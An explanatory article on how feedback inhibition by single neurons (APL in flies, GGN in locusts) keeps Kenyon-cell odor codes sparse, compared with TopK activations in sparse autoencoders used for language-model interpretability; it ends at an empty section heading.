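# How insect mushroom bodies keep their odor codes sparse, compared with TopK activations in sparse autoencoders

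## The odor circuit and the sparse autoencoder

The mushroom bodies are a pair of structures in the insect brain, one in each hemisphere, and the main site where insects learn to associate a smell with what follows it. Each contains a large population of neurons called Kenyon cells. Any one odor activates only a few percent of them, so neuroscientists call the representation sparse. A sparse autoencoder is an artificial neural network with a similar property. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, train one to represent a language model's internal state using a few active units out of a very large number. Many sparse autoencoders do this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Some models of the fly's olfactory system use the same rule to summarize how the mushroom body processes an odor.

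### From receptor to memory

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has the best-mapped mushroom body. Its odor pathway starts with the olfactory receptor neurons. Most of these express a single type of odorant receptor, and all the neurons that share a type send their axons to the same glomerulus, a small knot of nerve fibers in a region called the antennal lobe. An odor usually excites several receptor types to different degrees, so it produces a pattern of activity across the fly's 51 glomeruli. Projection neurons, most of which receive input from a single glomerulus, carry that pattern to the calyx, the part of the mushroom body where Kenyon cells receive input.

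In the calyx, about 150 projection neurons spread the pattern across roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells per hemisphere, according to *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses a connectome, a map of the synapses between neurons reconstructed from electron microscope images. A Kenyon cell has six claw-shaped dendritic endings on average, and each claw takes input from a single projection neuron. *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* (Prisco, Deimel and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of inputs as six to eight, more than half of which must be active together for the cell to fire. Each cell samples projection neurons mostly at random, and the wiring differs from fly to fly.

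The figure of 2,000 Kenyon cells is approximate. Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, counted 1,917 in a hemisphere of one fly and 2,580 and 2,597 in the two hemispheres of another. Most of the extra cells belonged to one type. Each cell of that type received input from just under six kinds of projection neuron on average in the second fly, compared with almost nine in the first.

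The axons of the Kenyon cells run in parallel from the calyx to the lobes, where they connect to output neurons and the circuit narrows again. Aso and colleagues (2014), in *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, counted only 34 output neurons per hemisphere, of 21 types. Li and colleagues later added 14 unusual types. Activity in some output neurons makes the fly approach, and activity in others makes it avoid. Dopamine neurons, which signal reward or punishment, meet the output neurons in 15 compartments along the lobes.

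Memories form at the synapses between Kenyon cells and output neurons. If a Kenyon cell is active when dopamine arrives in a compartment, its synapse onto that compartment's output neuron weakens. If an experimenter pairs an odor with an electric shock, the Kenyon cells that responded to the odor then excite the output neurons for approach less strongly, so avoidance outweighs approach the next time the odor comes. One difficulty, according to Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024) in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, is that dopamine seems to spread through the whole compartment, reaching active and silent Kenyon cells alike. The memory's specificity to one odor then depends only on which cells were active. If a harmless odor activates the same cells, the fly will avoid that odor too.

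### What "sparse" means

In one set of experiments that Parnas and colleagues cite, odors activated 59% of projection neurons on average but only 6% of Kenyon cells. The usual range for Kenyon cells is 5 to 10%, though the figure depends on how one counts. Srinivasan, Daste and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice*, reanalyzed recordings of 124 Kenyon cells in one fly, which smelled seven odors six times each. On a single trial, about 12% of the cells responded. About 5% were reliable cells, which responded to that odor in more than half of its trials. The other 7% were unreliable cells, which varied from trial to trial. Over all six trials, 29% of the cells responded at least once but in no more than half of the trials. An active fraction of 5% therefore counts only the reliable cells and omits more than half of the cells that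 respond on an average trial.

The word has three senses, which Betkiewicz, Lindner and Nawrot (2020), in *Circuit and Cellular Mechanisms Facilitate the Transformation from Dense to Sparse Coding*, keep apart. Under population sparseness, a stimulus activates a small fraction of the neurons. Under lifetime sparseness, a neuron responds to only a few stimuli. Temporal sparseness means that a neuron, when it does respond, fires only a few spikes. They quantify sparseness with a modified form of the Treves–Rolls measure,

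$$s = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the response of cell $i$ to one odor and $N$ is the number of cells. If a fraction $f$ of the cells respond with equal strength $a$ and the others stay silent, the mean is $fa$, the mean square is $fa^2$, and $s$ comes out as $1-f$. A code with 5% of its cells active scores 0.95. Let the index run over time bins instead of cells and the same formula gives temporal sparseness; let it run over odors, for one cell, and it gives lifetime sparseness.

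Abdelrahman, Vasilaki and Lin (2021), in *Compensatory variability in network parameters enhances memory performance*, imagine a mushroom body in which the same 10% of cells respond equally to every odor. It would have normal population sparseness, but its activity would carry no information about which odor was present. Their simulations produced a milder version of this problem. They gave the model's Kenyon cells the variation in thresholds, input numbers and input strengths measured in real ones, while keeping an average of 10% of the cells active. Across 20 odors, more than half of the cells never responded and some others responded almost indiscriminately. The model fly became worse at telling rewarded odors from punished ones.

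### How much two codes overlap

Suppose two odors each activate a random fraction $f$ of the Kenyon cells, independently of each other. A given cell then responds to both with probability $f^2$. With 5% active, the two odors share 0.25% of all cells, or five out of 2,000. With 30% active, they share 9%, or 180 cells.

How much one memory interferes with another depends on the share of the second odor's cells whose synapses were already weakened by training on the first. That share is $f$, which is five cells in 100 for the sparse code and 180 in 600 for the dense one. The interference grows with the number of memories. After training on ten odors, the fraction of Kenyon cells that responded to at least one of them, and so had their output altered, is $1-(1-f)^{10}$, which is 40% when $f$ is 5% and 97% when $f$ is 30%.

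Real Kenyon cells are not interchangeable, and the calculation can take that in. Let $p_i$ be the share of all odors to which cell $i$ responds. For two odors drawn at random, cell $i$ responds to both with probability $p_i^2$, so the expected overlap is the average of $p_i^2$ over the cells:

$$\overline{p^2} = f^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The minimum overlap is thus $f^2$, and any variation in how often different cells respond adds to it. In the population where the same 10% of cells always respond, $f^2$ is 1%, the variance is 9%, and the overlap is 10%. Population sparseness lowers the minimum, but the code only gets near it if the cells also respond about equally often, which is why lifetime sparseness matters too.

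The description above applies to the average pair of odors. Odors that excite similar receptors have codes that overlap more, and flies find them hard to tell apart. Srinivasan and colleagues found that similar odors share most of their reliable cells but not most of their unreliable ones. They propose that a fly could learn to tell such odors apart by using the unreliable cells, given enough training trials.

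Parnas and colleagues give reasons against using one cell per odor, which would be the best code by this arithmetic alone. Two thousand cells could then encode at most 2,000 odors, and since Kenyon cells vary from trial to trial, the fly would miss an odor whenever its one cell failed to respond. Some overlap between codes also helps a fly apply what it has learned about one mixture to similar ones, which is useful because natural smells are mixtures whose composition varies.

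### The sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. Researchers want to identify from this vector which properties of the text, called features, the model has detected, such as that a passage is in French or mentions a dog. Individual numbers in the vector often respond to several seemingly unrelated features, so researchers can't assume that each number tracks just one.

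*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. Using these directions lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, but a reading of one feature then also picks up a little of every other feature present. This interference is low when few features are present at once.

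"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, training kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to large models. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, see ample evidence for superposition in neural networks. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed units, those of the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools, and reports that ordinary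 design improvements make 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, build on a related finding that a language model's neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. If this line of work holds up, researchers will need sparse autoencoders less than they thought, but the autoencoders select their active units the same way in either case.

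A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation vector $x$ of length $d$ and tries to rebuild it from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the two steps are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

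The encoder, on the left, multiplies the centered input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset for each unit, and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). The result $z$ has $n$ entries, called latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. The decoder, on the right, is the dictionary. Each latent has a column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a direction in the original space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' columns, weighted by the latents' values, plus the offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, deliberately say "latent" and not "feature" because researchers still have to establish that the two match.

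The expansion from $d$ inputs to $n$ latents resembles the step from projection neurons to Kenyon cells. But training sets every encoder weight, whereas the wiring onto Kenyon cells is mostly random and the fly learns by changing the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons.

Good reconstruction alone would not make $z$ sparse. The quantity to keep small is L0, the number of latents active on one input, or its average over inputs. A count is awkward to minimize by gradual adjustment of weights, because it only changes in jumps, so the baseline uses an L1 penalty instead: training minimizes

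$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the last term is the sum of the latents' absolute values times a chosen constant $\lambda$. This pushes many latents to zero, but it also shrinks those that stay active. Take a single active latent whose dictionary column has length one, and let $a$ be the value that would reconstruct the input exactly. Minimizing $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z=a-\lambda/2$, which is too small by a fixed amount however large $a$ is.

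The alternative is to set the number of active units directly with a k-winners-take-all operation, which leaves only the k most strongly driven units active. TopK uses this operation as an activation function, $z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$, so L0 equals k by construction and the L1 penalty is no longer needed. Dasgupta, Hattori and Navlakha (2022), in *A neural theory for counting memories*, describe the fly's odor code in the same way. In their model, each Kenyon cell sums its inputs, a single inhibitory neuron called APL suppresses the population in return, and only the 100 most active of 2,000 cells remain active. This is an idealization, since the recordings show no fixed number of active Kenyon cells from trial to trial.

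### When the input grows stronger

Odors differ widely in how strongly they drive the fly's receptors. Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, added up published firing rates over 24 receptor types. Isoamyl acetate evoked 2,030 spikes per second, about seven times the 286 evoked by δ-decalactone. The antennal lobe evens out much of this difference, and they calculated that the corresponding totals for projection neurons are 1,238 and 937. Some difference remains at the projection neurons' terminals, where Prisco and colleagues measured stronger responses to 3-octanol than to 4-methylcyclohexanol. They found no significant difference between the two odors in the Kenyon-cell claws across the synapse.

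A fixed threshold works poorly with such variation. If a population's summed inputs follow a bell curve around zero and 5% of the units exceed the threshold, doubling every input raises that share to about 21%. The overlap between two random codes then grows from 0.25% to about 4% of the population, even though the identity of each stimulus is unchanged.

Activation vectors vary in length too, and Gao and colleagues remove that variation before encoding by subtracting each vector's mean and rescaling the vector to length one. TopK would hold the count at k even without this step, because multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Both systems must keep few units active when the strength of the input varies. A computer can do this by sorting the values, but a mushroom body has to do it with neurons and synapses.

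## A single neuron that inhibits the whole population: the locust

In the locust, neuroscientists can put an electrode into one neuron of such a circuit, change its voltage and record how other neurons respond. The locust's mushroom body has the same layout as the fly's but is larger, with about 50,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. It is also much more densely wired. A fly's Kenyon cell has about six inputs, whereas a locust's receives input from about half of the roughly 830 projection neurons, according to Papadopoulou (2010), in *Gain Control and Sparse Representations in the Olfactory System of the Locust and Fly*.

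With so many inputs, the timing of spikes matters as much as their number. During an odor, inhibitory neurons in the antennal lobe make the projection neurons fire in rhythm, at about 20 cycles per second. An electrode in the mushroom body records this rhythm in the local field potential, the combined electrical signal of many cells. When an odor's concentration rises 1,000-fold, the projection neurons' total firing hardly changes, but their spikes become more synchronized. Kenyon cells are very sensitive to synchrony because their ion channels amplify inputs that arrive close together, and rhythmic inhibition ends each opportunity to fire after about half a cycle. A cell therefore fires only if enough inputs arrive within roughly 25 milliseconds.

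By a rough calculation, Kenyon-cell activity should then rise steeply as more projection neurons fire together. Suppose each Kenyon cell connects to any given projection neuron with probability one half and fires if it receives at least 59 inputs within one such window. If 100 projection neurons fire within the window, the number of inputs per cell follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so about 4% of the cells fire. With 110 projection neurons, 25% of the cells fire, and with 120, 61% do.

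Real Kenyon cells don't behave like this. Some respond to an odor at every concentration, and others respond only within a narrow range and stop firing above it. Papadopoulou concluded that the circuit needs gain control, a mechanism that weakens the input's effect as the input grows stronger.

### The loop between the Kenyon cells and GGN

Papadopoulou looked for this mechanism in the giant GABAergic neuron (GGN), the locust's counterpart of the fly's APL neuron. Each side of the brain has one GGN, which branches into both the Kenyon cells' output lobes and the calyx. It releases GABA, an inhibitory neurotransmitter, and its voltage rises and falls smoothly without ever spiking. Other non-spiking neurons in the locust release more transmitter the more they depolarize (the further their internal voltage rises from its negative resting level).

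When Papadopoulou presented the odor octanol at six concentrations spanning six orders of magnitude, GGN depolarized more at higher concentrations. In five such experiments, the size of its depolarization correlated with the power of the local field potential (r = 0.93), so GGN depolarized most when the Kenyon cells' input was most synchronized.

To find out which cells excite GGN, Papadopoulou recorded from GGN and a single Kenyon cell at the same time, and made the Kenyon cell fire by injecting current. Across 11 Kenyon cells, one spike depolarized GGN by 0.88 millivolts on average, and by nearly 2 in some pairs. GGN's response began sharply after a short delay, which suggests a direct synapse. Electrically stimulating many Kenyon cells together depolarized GGN by 15 to 20 millivolts at most. A train of pulses at 25 per second, close to the natural rhythm, reproduced the sustained depolarization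 that GGN shows during an odor. Stimulating the projection neurons instead produced responses with long and variable delays, which suggests that projection neurons reach GGN only through other cells.

The return path, from GGN to the Kenyon cells, was harder to isolate, because an odor changes a Kenyon cell's excitation and its inhibition at once. Papadopoulou therefore used current instead of an odor. A pulse of current made a Kenyon cell fire about five spikes. Papadopoulou then gave a second pulse while injecting enough current into GGN to depolarize it about as much as an odor does. In eight Kenyon cells, this cut the number of spikes by about 55% on average.

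Papadopoulou also depolarized GGN by stimulating a group of Kenyon cells far from the recorded cell. The recorded cell's spikes fell by about 85%, and stronger stimulation reduced them further. This experiment included the complete loop, in which activity in one group of Kenyon cells suppressed a cell outside the group through GGN, which connects to both. Papadopoulou suggested that the effect was larger because synaptic input triggers transmitter release more readily than current injected at one arbitrary point in a huge cell.

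The spikes in these experiments came from injected current, so GGN must act at least partly on the Kenyon cells themselves. It may do so by shunting, in which GABA opens channels that let excitatory current leak out of the cell. Papadopoulou couldn't rule out that GGN also reduces how much transmitter the projection neurons release.

### The loop during an odor

Only a few Kenyon cells respond to any one odor, so directly measuring the loop's effect on their odor responses would take a very large number of recordings. Papadopoulou instead recorded from neurons in the β lobe, one of the output lobes, where about 30 neurons each receive input from about 5,000 Kenyon cells. Injecting depolarizing current into GGN during an odor silenced six of eight β-lobe neurons and reduced the firing of the other two by 96% and 82%. With no odor present, depolarizing GGN had no effect on spikes that Papadopoulou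 evoked by injecting current into β-lobe neurons, so GGN must have inhibited the β-lobe neurons through the Kenyon cells.

These experiments pushed GGN beyond its normal response, so they measure how much inhibition it can deliver. Reducing its activity better shows what it normally contributes. When Papadopoulou hyperpolarized GGN, making its voltage more negative, local field potential power rose to 125% of its usual level during an odor, and the firing of a β-lobe neuron rose to 140%. Both changes are modest, possibly because the current didn't reach all of GGN's branches. Papadopoulou also tried to destroy GGN with a dye that becomes toxic under blue light. This succeeded in only one animal, where field potential power rose by about 300%. The field potential also reflects the currents flowing into Kenyon cells better than it reflects their spikes.

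The loop only partly cancels the effect of concentration. The field potential in the β lobe, a rough measure of the Kenyon cells' output, still grew with odor concentration. Papadopoulou thought the cells were probably both firing more and synchronizing more.

One reason the loop holds activity in a particular range may be how the locust learns. β-lobe neurons usually fire once per cycle, and their synapses from Kenyon cells strengthen or weaken depending on exactly when in the cycle the β-lobe neurons fire. When GGN was hyperpolarized, these neurons fired several times per cycle. Papadopoulou hypothesizes that GGN keeps the Kenyon cells' output low enough for this timing-based learning to work.

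A second inhibitory neuron, which has branches in the β lobe, inhibits GGN. At rest, GGN's voltage constantly shows small dips, and Papadopoulou traced each of them to a spike in this second neuron. GGN inhibits the neuron in return, more strongly the more GGN depolarizes. Papadopoulou suggested that the second neuron limits GGN's release of GABA when there is no odor. Kenyon cells might overcome this limit by firing twice. When Papadopoulou stimulated them with two pulses up to a second apart, GGN responded more strongly to the second pulse. Kenyon cells that respond to an odor typically fire about two spikes 200 milliseconds apart.

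Papadopoulou and three colleagues reported the main results in *Normalization for Sparse Encoding of Odors by a Wide-Field Interneuron* (*Science*, 2011). They call the loop "normalizing" because the inhibition each Kenyon cell receives grows with the activity of the whole population.

How tightly such a loop controls the population depends on its loop gain, the amount of inhibition that returns for each unit of total activity. According to Papadopoulou's thesis, it was not known what the gain was or how far the loop compresses the range of the Kenyon cells' output.

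The figure of 0.88 millivolts per spike is not enough to determine the loop gain, which probably changes with the level of activity. In *Feedback inhibition and its control in an insect olfactory circuit*, Ray, Aldworth and Stopfer (2020) later found that Kenyon cells fire about 0.15 spikes per second on average during an odor. In a population of 50,000, this comes to 7,500 spikes per second, or 375 per cycle. If their effects simply added up, 375 spikes would depolarize GGN by more than 300 millivolts, yet a strong odor depolarizes it by only about 10. An extra spike must therefore have much less effect when many Kenyon cells are active than when few are.

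### Feedforward or feedback

An earlier explanation of Kenyon-cell sparseness relied on feedforward inhibition, which is driven by the cells' input rather than their output. Perez-Orive, Mazor and colleagues (2002), in *Oscillations and Sparsening of Odor Representations in the Mushroom Body*, attributed the inhibition to about 60 neurons in the lateral horn, the other brain region that receives projection-neuron axons. They proposed that each volley of projection-neuron spikes excites both the Kenyon cells and the lateral-horn neurons, and that the lateral-horn neurons then inhibit the Kenyon cells about half an oscillation cycle later.

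*Adaptive regulation of sparseness by feedforward inhibition* (Assisi, Stopfer and colleagues, 2007) used a computer model to show how this arrangement could keep the code sparse at high concentrations. Each lateral-horn neuron in the model receives input from all the projection neurons. At low concentrations, the projection neurons' spikes are spread out in time, so the lateral-horn neurons reach their thresholds slowly. At high concentrations, the spikes bunch together and the lateral-horn neurons fire up to 10 milliseconds earlier in each cycle, even though the average timing of the projection neurons stays the same. Most of the extra Kenyon-cell spikes that a stronger odor would cause come late in the cycle, so the earlier inhibition prevents them.

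To test whether this shift in timing was essential, they cancelled it by adding a delay that grew with concentration. Inhibition still became stronger and more synchronized as concentration rose, but at the highest concentration 13,080 of the model's 15,000 Kenyon cells fired at least once. With the shift intact, the number of Kenyon-cell spikes had stayed nearly constant across concentrations. The mechanism tolerated a fixed extra delay of only up to about 2 milliseconds, and delays beyond about 3 milliseconds produced unrealistic activity.

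The 2007 model had the anatomy wrong, since the lateral horn's inhibitory neurons do not extend to the Kenyon cells. Gupta and Stopfer's 2012 study of the lateral horn helped establish this. *Optimality of sparse olfactory representations is not affected by network plasticity*, co-written by three of the four researchers behind the 2007 model, keeps the idea of a time window that changes with concentration but attributes the rhythmic inhibition to GGN instead. Some of the older evidence fit either source. Picrotoxin, a drug that blocks the effect of GABA, makes Kenyon cells fire more spikes over a wider part of the cycle, but it would do so whichever neuron released the GABA.

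Kee, Sanda and colleagues (2015), in *Feed-Forward versus Feedback Inhibition in a Basic Olfactory Circuit*, asked which features of the locust's odor responses depend on the type of inhibition. They built two versions of a model in which GGN inhibited 15,000 Kenyon cells. The Kenyon cells excited GGN in the feedback version, and the projection neurons excited it in the feedforward version. The table compares the two versions, at medium odor concentrations, with recordings from locusts.

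| | Feedback model | Feedforward model | Locust recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells active | 11.5% | 8.5% | about 10% |
| Spikes per active cell | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1 to 3 |
| Order of activity in a cycle | projection neurons, Kenyon cells, lateral-horn neurons, GGN | projection neurons, lateral-horn neurons, GGN, Kenyon cells | projection neurons, Kenyon cells, lateral-horn neurons, GGN |

Neither sparseness nor usefulness for recognizing odors could distinguish the two circuits. The feedforward circuit even made slightly fewer errors when Kee and colleagues used Kenyon-cell activity to classify odors. The order of activity is much better evidence. If the Kenyon cells excite GGN, its response has to follow theirs, as it does in real locusts. In a simplified model with one cell of each type, feedback inhibition produced this order at every strength Kee and colleagues tried. With feedforward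 inhibition, GGN peaked before the Kenyon cell at all but the weakest strength.

As concentration rose, the total number of Kenyon-cell spikes increased more in the feedforward version. In the feedback version, the total stayed roughly constant, but more cells contributed to it. This would be expected if GGN responds to the Kenyon cells' summed output, which is the same for 1,000 cells firing three spikes each as for 3,000 cells firing one. A k-winners-take-all operation instead holds the number of active cells steady.

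### Whether one neuron can reach them all

The feedback account requires a voltage change in GGN's lobe branches to reach its branches in the calyx, 400 to 500 micrometers away. The signal spreads passively in GGN, without the spikes that would regenerate it along the way, so it weakens as it leaks through the membrane and wherever the neuron branches. Ray and colleagues traced about 65 millimeters of GGN's fibers and found that it had more branch points than 99.95% of the nearly 97,000 neurons in a public database. If the signal faded too much before reaching the calyx, GGN's inhibition there would have to arise from local connections instead.

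Ray and colleagues tried to measure the loss directly but got unclear results, so they built an electrical model of GGN from its traced shape, divided into 5,283 compartments. When they raised the voltage at the base of the lobe branch by 11 millivolts, about as much as a strong odor does, the calyx branches depolarized by 5 to 9 millivolts. In other non-spiking invertebrate neurons, changes of 2 to 5 millivolts are enough to affect the next cell. They concluded that GGN can inhibit Kenyon cells throughout the calyx. This held for all but the most extreme values of the electrical resistances, which nobody had measured definitively in GGN. They assumed that ion channels are evenly distributed, and an uneven distribution could make parts of the real neuron behave differently.

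For weak odors, the signal might still fade too much. Ray and colleagues speculate that GGN then inhibits only the neighbors of an active Kenyon cell, through local synapses in the calyx. The fly's APL neuron receives such synapses, but it is not known whether GGN does. A strong odor would produce winner-take-all competition across the whole population, and only the most strongly driven cells would fire.

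Ray and colleagues then connected the model GGN to 50,000 model Kenyon cells. When all synapses of a given type had the same strength, the Kenyon cells fired in a few synchronized bursts, and GGN's voltage showed isolated peaks instead of the sustained depolarization seen in real recordings. To reproduce that depolarization, they had to vary the strengths of the synapses onto Kenyon cells, with many weak ones and a few strong ones. Some Kenyon cells then fired far more than the rest. Similarly, in recordings from 147 real Kenyon cells, most cells fired few or no spikes and a few fired many.

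Deleting the busiest Kenyon cells from the model showed that the cells compete with one another. When Ray and colleagues removed every cell that fired more than five spikes, GGN's response weakened and other cells became highly active. However, fewer cells became highly active than had been removed, and the population's total number of spikes fell with each round of deletions. The loop in this model therefore made up for only part of the lost activity.

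Their recordings from real locusts also show that GGN does not simply follow the Kenyon cells' activity. In 40 of 169 GGN-odor pairs, GGN hyperpolarized at some point during the response. The same GGN could depolarize in response to one odor and hyperpolarize to another.

The second inhibitory neuron, which Ray and colleagues call the "inhibitor of GGN", probably causes GGN's hyperpolarization during odors. They couldn't find this neuron with their electrodes, but they inferred its spikes from dips in GGN's voltage. In data from 47 GGNs, the dips became more frequent during an odor, and the increase began while GGN was still depolarized. GGN should have been inhibiting the other neuron then, so a release from GGN's inhibition cannot explain the increase. In the model, mutual inhibition alone never produced odor-evoked hyperpolarization in GGN at any of the settings they tried. The hyperpolarization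 appeared once they added excitation to the inhibitor from either the Kenyon cells or the projection neurons.

Ray and colleagues therefore predict that an odor-driven pathway, which they could not identify, excites the inhibitor. Papadopoulou had already suspected that the inhibitor receives input from Kenyon cells, because strongly stimulating those cells first excited GGN and then inhibited it. The inhibitor's activity at rest must come from somewhere else, because the dips continued after Ray and colleagues silenced the projection neurons and Kenyon cells by cutting the nerves that carry odor signals. If the predicted pathway exists, two odors that evoke the same total activity in the Kenyon cells could still produce different amounts of feedback inhibition, depending on how strongly each excites the inhibitor.

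## What happens when the fly's inhibitory neuron is blocked

Papadopoulou could weaken the locust's GGN during an odor but managed to destroy it in only one animal. The fly allows a cleaner test because researchers can use genetics to block a chosen neuron's output in a living animal. Lin and colleagues blocked the APL neuron's output this way, then tested whether the flies could still remember odors well enough to tell them apart. Theorists had long argued that sparse codes keep memories separate, but no earlier experiment had linked sparseness to behavior.

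### Tools for controlling one neuron

Lin and colleagues mainly used *shibire*, a mutant form of a protein that neurons need to recycle vesicles, the small packets from which they release transmitter. Above about 30 °C, the mutant protein stops the recycling, and the neuron runs out of vesicles. It still responds to its inputs but releases no transmitter. Before imaging, the team held the flies at 32 °C for at least 15 minutes and gave them 10 to 15 puffs of odor to use up the remaining vesicles.

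The block stops a neuron's output but leaves its own activity intact, so the researchers could record from the same cells using calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it is active, and a protein called GCaMP3 glows more brightly as the calcium level rises. This method covers many cells at once but measures their spikes only indirectly.

Blocking vesicle recycling with *shibire* leaves used vesicles fused to the cell's outer membrane, and the enlarged membrane could change how the neuron sums its inputs. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the key experiments with tetanus toxin, which prevents vesicles from fusing. They switched on the toxin gene in young adult flies for 16 to 24 hours and used an inactive version of the toxin as a control. To activate neurons instead of blocking them, they used dTRPA1, a channel that opens above 25 °C and excites any neuron that carries it.

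Targeting the APL neuron alone was harder. The available genetic switches also worked in many other cells, and one worked in about 60% of the projection neurons. Lin and colleagues combined two switches so that a gene turned on only in cells where both were active, and they saw it in no neuron other than APL. One step of this method depends on chance, so the gene turned on in both APL neurons in some flies, in one in others, and in neither in the rest. Hemispheres with an unaffected APL neuron could serve as controls.

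### Both halves of the loop

Lin and colleagues first blocked the output of all the Kenyon cells. The cells' own odor responses rose sharply, both with *shibire* and with the toxin, which suggests that their output normally feeds back to inhibit them. Projection neurons showed no such rise, so this inhibition must act within the mushroom body and not at an earlier stage.

Lin and colleagues then blocked one class of Kenyon cell at a time. The three main classes differ in which lobes their axons enter. About half of the population are αβ cells, a third are γ cells and a sixth are α′β′ cells. Blocking the γ cells or the α′β′ cells changed nothing in any lobe. Blocking the αβ cells slightly raised their own responses, but by far less than blocking the whole population did. If each class had its own separate feedback, blocking any class would have raised that class's responses. They concluded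 that all Kenyon cells contribute to a shared inhibition that returns to all of them, so when one class is blocked, the others maintain the inhibition.

A simple linear calculation shows why a partial block achieves so little. Let $E$ be the Kenyon cells' total activity without inhibition, $G$ the loop gain, and $q$ the share of the activity that still reaches the inhibitory neuron. The total activity $R$ is then

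$$R = E - GqR, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{E}{1+qG}.$$

*Conflicting adaptations in an inhibitory feedback circuit* (Bergmann, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that silencing the APL neuron raises Kenyon-cell responses two- to threefold. A threefold rise corresponds to a gain of 2. With that gain, blocking all of the cells would raise activity by 200%, blocking half would raise it by 50%, and blocking a sixth would raise it by only 12.5%.

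Experiments support part of the linear assumption. Bergmann and colleagues recorded from the Kenyon cells and the APL neuron during seven odors and found that the APL neuron's response was roughly proportional to the Kenyon cells'. But the calculation predicts larger increases than Lin and colleagues saw, and it predicts them in every lobe. Heating alone slightly lowered the responses of some control flies, which may have hidden small increases. Only the αβ cells responded more strongly, which may also reflect the limited spread of activity within the APL neuron that Parnas and colleagues describe.

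To show that Kenyon cells excite the APL neuron, Lin and colleagues put the heat-activated channel into the Kenyon cells. Warming these flies raised the APL neuron's calcium signal by 190% on average and made the neuron release transmitter. Heat had neither effect in flies that carried the channel gene without the genetic switch that turns it on. Conversely, blocking the Kenyon cells' output abolished the APL neuron's response to odors, and the response returned when the flies cooled down.

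These results left open whether the Kenyon cells excite the APL neuron directly or through other cells. Maps of the fly's synapses have since shown direct connections. Bergmann and colleagues cite counts showing that the APL neuron receives 36 times as many synapses from Kenyon cells as from projection neurons overall, and 9.5 times as many in the calyx. Masuda-Nakagawa, Ito and colleagues (2014) independently found in *A single GABAergic neuron mediates feedback of odor-evoked signals* that the APL neuron in fly larvae needs the Kenyon cells' output to respond to odors.

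Lin and colleagues tested the other half of the loop, the APL neuron's effect on the Kenyon cells, by activating the neuron or blocking its output and recording the Kenyon cells' odor responses. Activating the APL neuron with heat almost completely suppressed these responses. Blocking its output, with either *shibire* or the toxin, greatly increased them. In hemispheres where the APL neuron carried no *shibire*, heat slightly reduced the responses, so the temperature itself cannot explain the increase.

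### The effect on the odor code

Responses can grow stronger without more cells responding, so Lin and colleagues tested whether more cells responded by imaging the Kenyon cells' cell bodies while presenting seven odors, including ethyl acetate, 3-octanol and isoamyl acetate. They mapped activity for each odor by pixel, without outlining individual cells. A pixel counted as responsive if its brightness rose by at least two standard deviations of its normal fluctuation. Using pixels adds noise but should not bias the comparison much, because if every cell covers the same number of pixels, population sparseness and the correlation between responses to two odors are the same as when measured from individual cells.

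Blocking the APL neuron made each odor activate a larger part of the map. It also reduced population sparseness and made the maps of different odors more alike. Blocking the Kenyon cells' output had the same effects. Because the two manipulations break the loop at opposite points, these matching results are good evidence that the loop itself keeps the code sparse.

The maps don't show how many cells are active. Based on the 2014 results, Bergmann and colleagues assume in their computer model of the circuit that 10% of Kenyon cells respond to an odor normally and 20% respond without inhibition. If two odors activated independent sets of cells, this increase would raise their overlap from 1% to 4% of the population. Even without inhibition, 80% of the model's cells stay inactive because their input doesn't reach their thresholds.

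The higher correlation between odors does not follow from the lower sparseness. Two independent random codes have an expected correlation of zero however many cells are active. For all-or-none responses, correlation comes only from the variance term in the earlier formula for overlap, which grows when some cells respond to more odors than others. Its expected value is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{f(1-f)},$$

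where $f$ is the active fraction. The cells that joined in when the APL neuron was silent therefore cannot have been a fresh random set for each odor. Some of them probably responded to many odors. Better measurement may account for part of the rise, since noise lowers a measured correlation and strong responses stand out better from noise.

### Telling two mixtures apart

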